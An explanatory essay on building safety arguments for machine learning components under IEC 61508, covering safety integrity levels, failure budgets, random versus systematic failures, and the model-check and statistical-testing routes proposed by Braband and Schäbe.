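# Safety arguments for machine learning components under IEC 61508 and related functional safety standards

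## What does IEC 61508 require, and why is machine learning hard to fit in?

Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on its control and protection functions working correctly. For example, it includes a valve that shuts when a tank overfills, but not a thick tank wall. IEC 61508 is the main international standard for functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission began to publish it in 1998 and revised it in 2010. It applies to electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems in any industry. Committees have derived narrower standards from it for process plants (IEC 61511), machinery (IEC 62061), cars (ISO 26262) and railways (EN 50126 and its companions). Manufacturers usually pay an independent assessor to certify that a safety product complies.

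Machine learning is hard to fit into this scheme because much of what IEC 61508 requires of software assumes that a person wrote it from a specification. A learned component is a part of a system whose input-output behaviour engineers have fitted to data and then frozen for use. Other parts of the standard apply to such components without difficulty, and one small protection function is enough to illustrate the difference.

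### A tank and its protection

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses the example of a pressurised tank that separates gas from liquid. An ordinary control system adjusts an outlet valve to hold the pressure steady. If the valve closes by mistake, pressure builds up and the tank may explode.

Engineers look for such scenarios in a hazard and risk analysis. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which specialists go through the plant section by section and combine process quantities (pressure, flow, temperature, level) with guidewords such as "more", "less" and "none". Considering "more pressure", for example, leads them to the outlet valve. They note the cause, the consequence and the protection already in place, and grade how often the event will happen and how bad it will be.

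In Lundteigen's example the outlet valve closes by mistake once a year, and the acceptance criterion allows an unchecked overpressure once in 1,000 years. Protection must therefore cut the frequency by a factor of 1,000. She splits the factor between two devices. A mechanical relief valve supplies 10. The remaining 100 falls to an instrumented function: a pressure sensor, a programmable controller and a valve that shuts off the inflow. Each factor is the reciprocal of a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the device does nothing when the plant needs it, so that

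1 per year × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1 per 1,000 years.

The multiplication holds only if the two devices fail independently of each other.

The next step is to convert the number into a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four grades from SIL 1, the least strict, to SIL 4. A PFD of 1/100 lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen chooses the stricter grade. The relief valve gets no SIL because the standard has no design rules for purely mechanical equipment. The valve still counts towards functional safety because the definition in IEC 61508-4, quoted in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, includes "other risk reduction measures" as well as electronic ones.

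A real tank can overpressurise for several reasons, so Lundteigen uses layers of protection analysis, a table with one row per cause. Each row multiplies the frequency of the cause by the failure probability of every layer that would stop it, and the sum of the rows is the frequency of the accident. In her example, the existing layers leave one accident in 833 years, while the criterion is one in 10,000 years. Adding an instrumented function with a PFD of 0.05 reduces the frequency to one in 16,667 years. The analysis cannot credit the ordinary control system with a failure probability better than 0.1, however well it seems to work, because that would amount to assigning it a SIL without the evidence for one. The same limit would presumably apply to a learned controller that was not developed to the standard.

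The full set of limits is as follows.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) | High demand or continuous: average frequency of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

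The PFD column applies when demands on the function come no more than once a year, as with the tank. The hourly column applies when demands are more frequent or the function runs continuously in normal operation. The PFD limits are 10,000 times the hourly ones, and a year has 8,760 hours, so at one demand a year the two columns allow roughly the same frequency of accidents. A SIL 4 function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, or about 11,400 years. Some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, but railway signalling depends on it.

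All of this work belongs to the standard's safety lifecycle, which has 16 phases. Phases 1 to 5 run from the first concept to the allocation of SILs. Phases 6 to 8 cover planning for the system's installation, validation and operation, phases 9 to 13 cover its specification, construction, installation and validation, and the last three cover operation, modification and decommissioning. The safety requirements specification, a mandatory document that links the analysis to the design, sets out every safety function with its SIL. The plant's owner has to keep it current for as long as the plant runs, often 10 to 30 years. During that time staff record failures, recalculate the PFD and shorten the test intervals if equipment performs worse than expected. A modification sends the work back to whichever earlier phase it affects. Retraining a network on new data would count as a modification.

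Machine learning changes little in the early phases. Braband and Schäbe (2020) observe in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* that the analyst who sets a SIL already treats the control system as a black box and considers only the consequences of its failure. If a neural network replaced the tank's controller, the function would still need SIL 2, for the same reasons as before. The difficulty begins in phase 9, when somebody has to show that the network meets SIL 2.

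### Random and systematic failures

A pressure sensor may stop responding because a seal ages or a solder joint cracks. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will go, but thousands of them in similar service yield a rate. This is a random failure in the standard's sense: a hardware failure that occurs at an unpredictable time and has a rate. Reliability engineers can calculate with it. Suppose a single device suffers dangerous failures at a constant rate λ, that each failure stays hidden until the next test, and that staff test the device every τ hours. A hidden failure then lasts half the interval on average, and

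PFD ≈ λτ / 2.

If a sensor has one hidden failure per million hours and is tested yearly, its average probability of failure on demand is about 0.0044, which is within the SIL 2 range. If that is too high, the engineer can test more often or add a second sensor.

Now suppose that the programmer typed a trip limit of 160 bar where the specification had 16. The controller will miss every demand, from the first day, in every plant that runs the program. Testing the hardware more often won't fix this, and neither will adding a second controller that runs the same program. This is a systematic failure, one that follows deterministically from a cause such as a design error and can be eliminated only by changing the design or the process behind it. Hardware can also fail systematically, for instance because a valve is undersized, but the standard treats all software failures as systematic because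 a program does not wear out.

Many software faults cause failures only on unusual inputs, and those inputs arrive unpredictably, so one could assign the faults a failure rate. The standard partly allows for this through a limited route for software with a long record of failure-free use. But it mainly requires developers to apply measures that prevent or reveal mistakes, and these measures get stricter as the SIL rises.

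The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009) reproduces Part 7 of the first edition of IEC 61508, the standard's catalogue of techniques. One annex covers the control of random hardware failures, another the avoidance of systematic failures, and a third the safety integrity of software. The software entries include strongly typed programming languages, which let the compiler reject a program that uses a pressure where it needs a time; language subsets, which forbid constructs that are error-prone or hard to analyse; and diverse programming, in which separate versions of the same function run side by side and the system compares their results. An assessment schedule from The 61508 Association (2023) also covers how the work is managed. At every SIL, the assessor looks for a software development plan and a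 strategy that runs from procurement to modification.

No formula converts measures such as a typed language and a code review into a PFD below 10⁻². Lundteigen gives this as a reason for having SILs as well as numerical limits. PFD and PFH leave out some kinds of failure and give engineers little guidance on how to write software or organise the work, whereas the SIL determines how strict the rules on those matters should be. So an assessor who demands a measured error rate for a learned component is asking for evidence that conventional software at the same SIL does not supply, although conventional software does have code that people can read and check.

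Until the 1980s, as Lundteigen recounts, protection systems used electromechanical relays, and many specialists opposed replacing them with programmable controllers. They argued that software was less transparent than wiring and too easy for anyone to change, that its faults could stay hidden until a rare operating condition triggered them, and that no accepted practice existed for developing it. IEC 61508 grew out of the effort to meet those objections, and nearly all of them are now raised against neural networks. The standard met them by requiring discipline in writing programs, which is hard to apply to a neural network because its behaviour depends mainly on parameters learned from data.

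### How training fixes a component's behaviour

Imagine a supplier who offers to replace the tank's fixed pressure limit with a small neural network. It reads temperature, inflow and liquid level, and it closes the inlet early, when dangerous pressure is on its way. In the simplest form that Braband and Schäbe describe, the network computes

F(x) = Σᵢ vᵢ φ(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), for i = 1 to N.

Here x is the list of readings. Each of N units computes a weighted sum of the readings using its own weights wᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ and passes the result through a fixed curve φ. The network multiplies each of the N results by a further weight vᵢ and adds them up. If the total exceeds a threshold, the inlet valve closes. Larger networks stack many such layers.

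The formula alone does nothing useful, because its behaviour depends on the numbers v, w and b. Training finds them. The engineers collect records from the plant and label each with the right answer, "close" or "leave open". They choose a cost function C, which grows with the errors the network makes on those records, and they start from arbitrary parameters. A program then works out how C would respond to a small change in each parameter and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it:

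θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇C(θ(old)),

where θ stands for all the parameters together and η for the size of the step. It repeats this many times, until C stops falling or the engineers call a halt. Braband and Schäbe compare the procedure with fitting a straight line through points on a graph, with far more parameters and far more data. Afterwards the engineers freeze the numbers. A frozen network of this kind is a deterministic program that gives the same output for the same readings, though specialists disagree over whether its remaining errors count as random or systematic.

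Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, report how medical device regulators have placed machine learning systems in their existing categories. The regulators treat a learned system as software in which large parts were generated from data by other software, the training procedure. They scrutinize the data, the training procedure and the finished program because all three affect the result.

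Training reduces average error, which is a problem for a protection function because the events it must catch are rare. If the tank is read once a minute for a year, there are 525,600 records. If they include one overpressure event of ten minutes, a network that always answers "leave open" is right on more than 99.99 per cent of them, but its probability of failure on demand is 1. Engineers can give the rare records more weight in the loss function, but the network still has only one event to learn from. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) says that present learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because they rest on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

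### The safety case, and what learning takes away from it

In many industries, developers present the evidence for a system's safety in a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the tank, the top claim would be that the pressure trip achieves SIL 2 in this plant. Narrower claims would support it, each with its own evidence: that the hazard analysis found the causes of overpressure (HAZOP records), that the hardware is reliable enough (failure data and the PFD calculation), that the software meets its specification (reviews, analyses and test reports), that the assembled system works on site (validation tests), and that the staff will keep it working (maintenance procedures). A good case also states its assumptions, such as one demand a year, so that somebody notices when they stop being true.

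If the component is a neural network, most branches of this safety case remain valid. The software branch fails because its usual evidence relies on assumptions that hold for human-written programs but not for neural networks.

One premise of IEC 61508 is that the specification is complete. A conventional trip can be specified in one sentence: when the pressure reaches 16 bar, close the inlet valve. This defines the right response to every possible reading. The National Academies explain that a learned component has training examples as its specification, which always has gaps because nobody can collect an example of every combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two known ones will get a response between theirs. Some learning algorithms give little assurance of this. Camera images are even harder to specify, since nobody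 knows how to state formally what it takes for an image to contain a car. Some learned components do have a complete specification. For example, a network that replaces a known calculation, such as a braking distance, is fully specified by the formula, but a pedestrian detector has no such formula to rely on.

Conventional assurance also relies on tracing each requirement to the code that fulfils it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers use the backward trace to find functions that no one asked for. In a trained network, every parameter may contribute to every response, so no requirement can be traced to a specific part of the network. The network can also learn unwanted functions that a reviewer would have spotted in hand-written code, because no line of code shows them. The National Academies mention a classifier for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the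 background. Petersen and colleagues list medical cases, including a system that diagnosed hip fractures mostly from patient traits and hospital process data, almost regardless of the X-ray, and a melanoma detector that responded to surgical markings on the skin.

A reviewer can read the few lines of multiplication and addition that run the tank's network, find them correct, and still not know when the inlet valve will close, because that depends on the parameters. With three inputs and a handful of units, an engineer could plot F. An engineer cannot do this when the input is an image and the network has millions of parameters, and the National Academies add that formal methods for proving properties of networks do not scale to large deep ones. Verification then has to fall back on testing, which was only one of several sources of evidence in the conventional scheme.

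*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, describes the outcome as a set of gaps in assurance. Developers would have to close them before autonomous systems with AI reached an integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. Burton and colleagues look for the causes of the gaps in the sources of uncertainty within the assurance argument, which seems the right approach. The tank's network may work perfectly well without a specification, but there is less reason to believe that it does, and a test report that would have settled the question for a hand-written program supports a weaker conclusion. They propose extending the conventional methods and combining the extensions in one framework, and claim only that this "may go some way" towards reducing the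 gaps.

### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence in Table A.2 of Part 3 (2010 edition), which lists software architecture techniques with a recommendation for each SIL. Item 5, artificial intelligence for fault correction, is "not recommended" for SIL 2, SIL 3 and SIL 4, and has no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. Developers may still use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify it during safety planning and the assessor agrees.

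*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a short blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, takes the entry as guidance on AI in general and concludes that the standard does not recommend its use above SIL 1. Braband and Schäbe argue that the entry concerns only AI used to react to faults, where something in the control system breaks and an intelligent routine works out a repair while the plant is running. The next item in the table, dynamic reconfiguration, is also a reaction to faults and carries the same recommendation. Either would make the system's behaviour after a fault unpredictable. Braband and Schäbe call a network that performs the control function itself "a feature" rather than a reaction to a fault, so on their reading the entry does not cover it.

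Braband and Schäbe give two clause numbers for the description of the technique in Part 7, C.3.12 when they cite the table and C.3.9 when they quote the text. In the first edition, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, "Artificial intelligence fault correction" is C.3.12, and C.3.9 covers the re-execution of code after a fault. C.3.9 appears to be the number in the 2010 edition, the one in their reference list, so they probably mixed the two editions' numbering. This doesn't affect their argument, because the passage they quote under C.3.9 matches the wording of C.3.12 in the first edition.

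That wording favours the narrow reading. It covers fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision, and the advantage it lists for AI is that "the rules might be derived directly from the specifications" and checked against them. It cites only a 1986 conference paper on automatic programming and a 1989 textbook on expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by people. The clause was written for software with explicit rules and a specification behind them, and a learned component has neither, so the entry is probably not a considered judgement on neural networks.

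Still, the narrow reading does not remove the worry about unpredictable behaviour to which Braband and Schäbe trace the entry. A learned control function can raise the same worry without any fault to react to. They reply that such a function need only be statistically predictable, but this is a substantial claim that does not follow from anything in Table A.2. The wording is already broader in the railway industry, where Braband works. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the corresponding table in the railway software standard EN 50716 has an item called "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", with no mention of fault correction in its name. The responsible working group is preparing an amendment with guidance on AI, but the guidance on its use concerns areas that are not safety-critical. A railway standard cannot decide what IEC 61508 means, but EN 50716 shows that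 at least one committee of specialists preferred a broader term when it was free to choose new wording.

Even if everyone accepted the narrow reading of Table A.2, it would not help much. The 2010 edition would then contain no entry on learned control functions, but its general software requirements would still apply in full, including the specification, tracing and review that a learned component cannot provide in the usual form. The developer would still have to give the assessor a positive reason to believe that the network will close the valve. Later documents address machine learning directly, among them the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which Standards Australia's *Artificial intelligence* (2024) adopts unchanged.

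## How can a safety argument rest on an explicit model?

In 2020 Jens Braband, a railway signalling specialist at Siemens Mobility, and Hendrik Schäbe, an assessor at the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, proposed a way to give the assessor such a reason. The developer discloses the mathematical model behind the learned component, and the assessor checks it against established science. The errors that remain count against the failure budget, the total probability of dangerous failure that the SIL allows. Braband and Schäbe present this as ordinary assessment work because assessors already deal with control systems that contain complicated mathematics, though a learned component's behaviour is probabilistic.

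### From the SIL to the failure budget

The analyst sets the SIL while still treating the component as a black box. The level depends mainly on the consequences of failure, but also on anything that reduces the risk. Some components will not need a SIL. Braband and Schäbe expect none for an assistance system that a person can always override, but expect one for a nursing robot that gives out medicine or carries patients.

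Next the developer shows the model to the assessor, who compares it either with proven theory from physics, chemistry, mathematics or another science, or with a mathematical model already in accepted use. Braband and Schäbe's examples of accepted models are thermal models and brake curves, which relate a train's speed to the distance it needs to stop. They call this comparison the main part of the assessment. For the pressurised tank, the relevant theory would be conservation of mass and the gas laws. These determine how fast the pressure rises when more gas enters than leaves, so an assessor could immediately reject a model in which extra inflow lowered the pressure.

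The training data need a separate check. Braband and Schäbe ask that the component be trained in an environment typical of its later use, including the ways that environment changes. Every copy of the component must then run in a similar environment. They expect that developers may have to write some of these conditions as rules for the operator. For example, a tank network trained on one gas mixture might come with a rule against running it on another.

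The developer then has to decide how many errors to accept. Braband and Schäbe accept a network only if it classifies every training record correctly or the developer can calculate its error probability well. They are wary of even a single misclassified record because its neighbours are probably misclassified too and may turn up often in service. The developer also has to weight errors by their importance, because failing to close the tank's inlet can kill people, while closing it needlessly interrupts production.

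Any remaining error probability takes up part of the failure budget. At SIL 2, the tank's protection function must keep its probability of failure on demand below 0.01. A pressure sensor like the one in the earlier calculation uses 0.0044 of that. If the valve and the controller's hardware use another 0.0036, 0.002 is left, and the network may miss at most one demand in 500. Braband and Schäbe do the calculation for a classifier with a single measured input and find the mathematics complex even in that case.

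The obvious alternative to checking the model is a long record of operation without dangerous failure, but in their experience such records are hard to accumulate. They accept that the model check also has a drawback, since more flexible models are harder to analyse. They suggest that developers of critical systems should restrict themselves to types of model that an assessor can manage.

### Why more data cannot repair a wrong model

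Braband and Schäbe compare training to linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, and use regression to explain why they insist on the model. They take four small data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. Each set has eleven points, an average x of 9, an average y of 7.5, a correlation of about 0.82, and a best-fitting line of y = 3 + 0.5x. Someone who saw only these statistics would think the four sets were the same.

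The four sets look very different on a graph. In one, the points scatter loosely around the line, as the method assumes. In another, the points form a smooth arch, and the line misses the arch's right-hand end by almost 2. In a third, ten points lie exactly on a flatter line, and a single outlier pulls the fitted line upwards. In the fourth, ten points share one value of x and the eleventh sits far to the right, so the slope depends entirely on that one measurement. Braband and Schäbe draw four requirements for learned components from these examples: a correct model, representative data with adequate sampling, a way to detect outliers, and a measure of fit that the developer understands, including how it depends on the cost function.

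The arch is the most important case for the argument. Adding a million points from the same arch, over the same range, would not move the straight line or reduce its errors. More data reduce the uncertainty about which straight line fits best, but even that line is wrong because the data follow a curve.

Braking distance shows how a model can fit its data well and still be dangerously wrong outside their range. A train that slows at a steady 1 metre per second squared needs v²/2 metres to stop from v metres per second. Suppose an engineer records stops from speeds spread evenly between 10 and 20 metres per second and fits a straight line. The line is wrong by at most 9 metres within that range, which may well pass a test. At 40 metres per second, or 144 kilometres per hour, the line gives 492 metres, but the train needs 800. An assessor who knows mechanics would have rejected the line without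 looking at any data. Kinetic energy grows with the square of the speed, and a steady brake removes the same amount of energy over every metre, so the stopping distance must also grow with the square of the speed.

The best argument for the model check is that it can expose an error that no test score on the available records would show. But it works so well here partly because a straight line is very simple to check.

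### Which model can theory check?

In the braking example, the same formula describes how stopping distances arise in the world and is the function the computer evaluates once the deceleration has been estimated from the data. With a neural network, the function the computer evaluates is separate from the description of the world. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses f for the function that training produced and g for the true function, which is usually unknown. A further process determines how often each input x occurs. A description of g and the input process is a model of how the data arise, while the network itself is only f.

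Braband and Schäbe use the word "model" both for a function fitted to data and for a description of how the data arise. In their sketch of a learning system, the model is the flexible part that receives its parameters in training. The models that they say an assessor might have to examine are also fitted functions, such as neural networks, long short-term memory (a type of network for sequences) and autoencoders (networks trained to compress and restore their input). Their worked example, however, begins with an assumption about how a measured quantity is distributed in the world, and they end with the open problem of finding a model of the data generation process that a developer can justify in practice. They also quote Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, who want engineers to model how the data come about, or "at least some aspects" of it.

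An assessor can check a description of the physical process against scientific theory, such as the mechanics that relates distance to speed or the gas laws that relate pressure to inflow. No theory specifies what weight a temperature reading should have in a particular unit of the network. Even if the developer disclosed the architecture and every parameter, the assessor would have nothing in physics to compare them with. Braband and Schäbe say that the developer must disclose the model. For a safety argument to rest on that disclosure, the developer has to supply an explicit model of the process as well as the network.

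An accepted explicit model of the tank gives the right answer for any combination of readings, so the assessor can check the network's answers against it. Checking selected points is still a test, unless somebody also proves that the network cannot give a wrong answer between them. Such a model may also make the network unnecessary, because the plant could run the model instead. Sometimes there is a good reason not to, for example when a detailed simulation takes an hour and the valve has to close within a second.

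A partial model avoids the second weakness, and the phrase "at least some aspects" seems to allow one. Suppose the engineers cannot predict the pressure exactly but know that, all else equal, more inflow never makes it safer to leave the valve open. They can then require the network to follow the same rule, and for a network with three inputs they may be able to prove that it does. Such a proof would rule out one kind of absurd behaviour, but it would not give the error probability needed for the failure budget.

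### What the universal approximation theorem proves

A neural network is far more flexible than a straight line, and Braband and Schäbe ask whether it is the correct function for separating the data. They answer with a universal approximation theorem, a result that George Cybenko published in 1989. It concerns the simple network F described earlier, whose N units have weights v and w and offsets b. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. For a suitable curve φ, there exist a number of units N and values of v, w and b such that

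|F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

The theorem holds because each unit contributes a smooth step, and enough steps of the right height, position and steepness can trace any continuous shape. Braband and Schäbe call it "quite a strong result" and use it to advise developers to choose a network with a single hidden layer, make N large enough according to a convergence criterion from calculus, justify the cost function, and argue that a continuous function can separate the classes in the particular application. They regard the last of these as the hard part.

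If the true relationship is an arch, the theorem guarantees that some network of this form fits it, so the developer is not limited to a straight line. But it does not establish that the particular network in the controller fits, which the safety argument must show.

The theorem does not show where training ends up, which may be far from the parameters that Cybenko proved exist. The convergence criterion does not help much, because the target f is unknown. In calculus one can usually bound the distance between an approximation and its target, but here an engineer can only add units until the outputs stop changing, which shows that successive networks agree but not that they are close to f.

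A deeper difficulty is that the training data may not distinguish a good network from a bad one. A function h could equal f on every training record but leave the inlet valve open in some narrow range of temperatures that the plant has never recorded. If h is also continuous, the theorem guarantees a network that approximates it as closely as anyone likes. That network fits the training records almost exactly as well as one that approximates f, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the one that approximates f.

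This flexibility also weakens another part of the argument. A network with as many units as there are training records can generally reproduce any set of labels, including wrong ones. So if the developer follows the advice to make N large, classifying every training record correctly is very weak evidence about new inputs. A straight line that passed through a thousand points would be stronger evidence, because a line can't fit most sets of a thousand points.

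Two further limits matter for protection functions. The guarantee covers only a bounded region and does not constrain the network's output outside it. Also, a decision such as "close" or "leave open" jumps from one value to another, and a continuous function can approximate a jump closely only outside a thin zone around the point where the correct decision changes. The zone's small volume does not mean that inputs rarely fall there, since every dangerous event takes the tank through it.

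Braband and Schäbe list representative data, outliers and the cost function as separate questions that the theorem does not settle, and warn that leaving them unanswered may leave systematic flaws. In *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (2022), an article for the railway journal *Signal+Draht*, they no longer rely on flexibility alone. They require a method flexible enough to approximate the true decision function. The method must also be able to avoid overfitting, meaning a close fit to the training records that fails on new ones, and the theorem has no bearing on this requirement.

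### Are the errors random or systematic?

Counting the network's errors against the failure budget makes sense only if those errors have a probability, and many specialists doubt that they do. *Systematic Failures in Functional Safety and the Probability Measure* (Schäbe, 2025) quotes IEC 61508-4, which ties a random failure to "hardware degradation mechanisms" and calls a systematic failure "deterministically associated with a certain cause".

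By these definitions, a frozen network fails systematically, since it does not degrade. If it leaves the valve open for a certain set of readings today, it will do so for the same readings next year, in every plant that has a copy, and only retraining or redesign can correct it. Petersen and colleagues class biased data sets and fragile models as systematic errors because both, like ordinary bugs, come from an imperfect design process. They add that the standard is not explicit about machine learning. *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a 2017 study of the car industry's standard, similarly finds that faults peculiar to machine learning, such as those in the training set, cause failures no different in kind from those of programmed software.

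The definitions matter in practice because a developer who can classify errors as random has less reason to look for their causes. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures. It holds that machine learning has the same limitations and others.

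Some arguments on the other side are poor. *VEDLIoT* (2022), which describes a project on efficient deep learning, holds that "the probabilistic nature of deep learning" breaks the assumption that software has only systematic faults. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls all machine learning models stochastic and concludes that software design standards in their current form do not apply to them. But the white paper takes "random" and "systematic" from measurement theory, where a systematic error is a statistical bias, and the words have a different meaning in IEC 61508. Braband and Schäbe (2022) make a similar mistake when they write that the AI itself "is not deterministic", although they expressly restrict their article to systems frozen before use.

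The 2020 paper rightly points out that training involves randomness. The parameters depend on which records the engineers happened to collect, so a different sample would have produced a somewhat different network. Once the parameters are frozen, however, every copy of the network has the same ones. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Failure Modes in ML* questions whether even a frozen network is deterministic, because it performs huge numbers of rounded calculations whose combined effect is hard to determine. Rounding that varies from run to run could change a borderline decision, but it hardly explains why a network misses a pedestrian.

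The good argument places the randomness in the world. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, made it for ordinary software, five years before they wrote about AI. They treat a program as a fixed mapping from its history of inputs to an output. Some histories lead to a correct output and a much smaller number to an incorrect one. The program never changes, but the environment supplies the inputs unpredictably, and so the program enters the incorrect set at unpredictable times. Pai's formula for a frozen network expresses the same idea:

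probability of failure = Σₓ 1(x) · Pr(x),

where 1(x) equals 1 if the network answers input x wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly. The values 1(x) are deterministic and systematic. All the chance is in Pr(x), the probability of meeting the input.

Schäbe and Braband illustrate this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults took effect only when an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. The failures seemed random to an outsider, even though the fault had been in the program from the start.

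Schäbe and Braband's other example is the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused an inertial reference system from Ariane 4. They assume the system had worked without error on Ariane 4. On the first flight of Ariane 5, in June 1996, greater horizontal acceleration produced a number that the software could not convert, and the primary and back-up computers both crashed. In the formula, 1(x) was the same on both rockets, but Pr(x) for the fatal inputs rose from practically zero to practically one. A network's failure probability therefore holds only for a particular operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs in a particular use, and a safety argument is incomplete unless it states both.

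Schäbe and Braband get from a probability to a steady failure rate by using a theorem of Grigelionis on the sum of many independent, rarely occurring processes. The failures together approximate a Poisson process, in which events arrive at a constant average rate, if the environment triggers each fault rarely and independently, its influence does not drift over time, and the system restarts after each failure. An ordinary program can come close to this, but a learned component has more trouble because its errors tend to cluster and a restart does not help while the difficult input is still there. If the tank's network misjudges the readings in one minute of an overpressure event, it will probably misjudge the similar readings in the next.

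Pai's example of an aircraft system that warns pilots of "no entry" signs at airports shows how much clustering matters. A network examines twelve successive camera images, and the system reports a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the component a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴, and Pai sets a limit of 0.1 on the probability of missing the sign in any single image. If the images were independent, the chance of seven or more misses in twelve would be about 5 × 10⁻⁵, well below the allowed failure probability. But if the images were so alike that the network either found the sign in all of them or missed it in all of them, the chance would be 0.1, which is 500 times the allowed failure probability.

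Pai concedes that images from a moving camera are not independent. He defends assuming independence as a way to set requirements, and says developers must verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences. That defence holds as long as somebody tests whole sequences, because the limit for single images gives little protection by itself.

People who write standards disagree about whether a learned model has a failure rate. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, Pai (2023) reported that the question was already controversial on the joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, that is drafting guidance on machine learning in aircraft. The committee was split in the same way as engineers are over conventional software. According to Pai, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accepts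 failure rates for learned models, which he thinks contradicts the agency's position that software has none. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) lists quantitative evaluation of a dangerous failure rate as one of five ways to bring such components closer to the functional safety standards, and cites the technical specification IEC TS 62998-1 for this evaluation.

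Schäbe's own position is less clear. In the 2025 paper he repeats that systematic failures appear at random times because the environment triggers them. But he also writes that nobody knows how to describe them with probabilistic models, and that for some of them such models do not work at all. One of his examples is high voltage from a railway's traction supply, which destroys a device at once, whatever failure rate was measured in the laboratory. Another is a hacker, who chooses inputs rather than drawing them from a distribution. He restricts the paper to hardware, so it does not formally contradict the 2020 budget step. But the warning seems to apply to learned components too, since an attacker can search for inputs that a network gets wrong.

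The most convincing position combines systematic and probabilistic descriptions of failure. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) attributes erroneous outputs to insufficiencies in the model that are exposed by certain inputs, called triggering conditions. The insufficiency is systematic, but when a trigger occurs may be random. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) accepts that data-driven components fail systematically but still recommends setting a numerical target for their failures. Systematic faults contribute to the real failure rate even if nobody counts them, learned components are likely to retain many, and techniques exist for estimating how often they become active.

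On this reading, the budget step still applies, but it does not replace the search for causes. IEC 61508 defines random failures for hardware only, so a developer who counts a network's errors against the same budget is extending the standard and needs the assessor's agreement. The extension is cautious in one respect, because it leaves less of the budget for hardware failures. But it would be reckless if the developer used a tolerable error rate to justify leaving known errors uncorrected.

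In their 2022 article, Braband and Schäbe discuss what to do when a network fails on a record during validation. It will fail on that record again in service, and probably on similar ones, which they grant could be called a systematic error. They ask whether a company may still put the system into operation, and whether it must exclude the record and everything near it or demand a validation without any errors. They doubt that the last demand is workable, since errors may still appear in trial operation, and conclude that one may have to tolerate some errors and a corresponding hazard rate. They do not say who should decide which known errors are tolerable.

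### The analytical and the statistical route

The 2022 article divides the safety case for a learned function into two parts. The first covers the hardware and the program that runs the network. Braband and Schäbe consider this part relatively easy because the program only has to evaluate a fairly simple formula, though they note that the tools used to determine the parameters may also be relevant to safety. The second part covers the function's decisions, for which they see both an analytical and a statistical approach.

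The analytical route is a more modest form of the 2020 model check. Braband and Schäbe think that tests or operating experience can usually demonstrate the required failure rates only at low levels such as SIL 1, and that higher levels will usually need analysis. Such proofs succeed for computer architectures and data transmission, they argue, because engineers have found a sensible model. For a data link, an engineer can assume how often interference corrupts the bits of a message and then calculate how often a corrupted message would still pass its checksum. But this calculation relies on a checksum that a person designed and whose properties are known. A trained network lacks such known properties, so Braband and Schäbe now look for structure in both the data and the learning method. They expect a proof to be easier for data with a physical origin, such as sensor readings, and for methods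 that are easier to explain. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, may therefore have an advantage over neural networks.

They see a great practical benefit in this route because a developer could follow it under existing standards, without waiting for new ones. But they give no example of a learned component that has completed it, and they report that nobody had yet published a complete safety argument for an AI application.

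The statistical route treats the network as a black box. The developer trains it, freezes it and tests it on a large sample of cases whose correct answers are known. The cases can come from simulation or from running the network alongside the real system without letting it control anything. If the network makes no errors in n representative cases, its error probability is at most about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. For the tank, 300 cases without an error would support a bound of 0.01.

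Braband and Schäbe find the mathematics easy, but consider an adequate sample hard to obtain, partly because rare events yield few cases. Resampling the same records makes the sample look larger without adding knowledge. Simulating new records requires a suitable model of the data, so the developer again needs an explicit model. Developers can also cut sensor sequences into parts and recombine them to describe new objects. Showing that the sample is representative may take so much analysis that the developer ends up with a good statistical model of the problem, which could replace the network. Braband and Schäbe still judge the sampling approach feasible, especially where equipment can collect the data automatically. Their closing list of requirements assigns tests and operating experience to low SILs and analytical models to higher ones.

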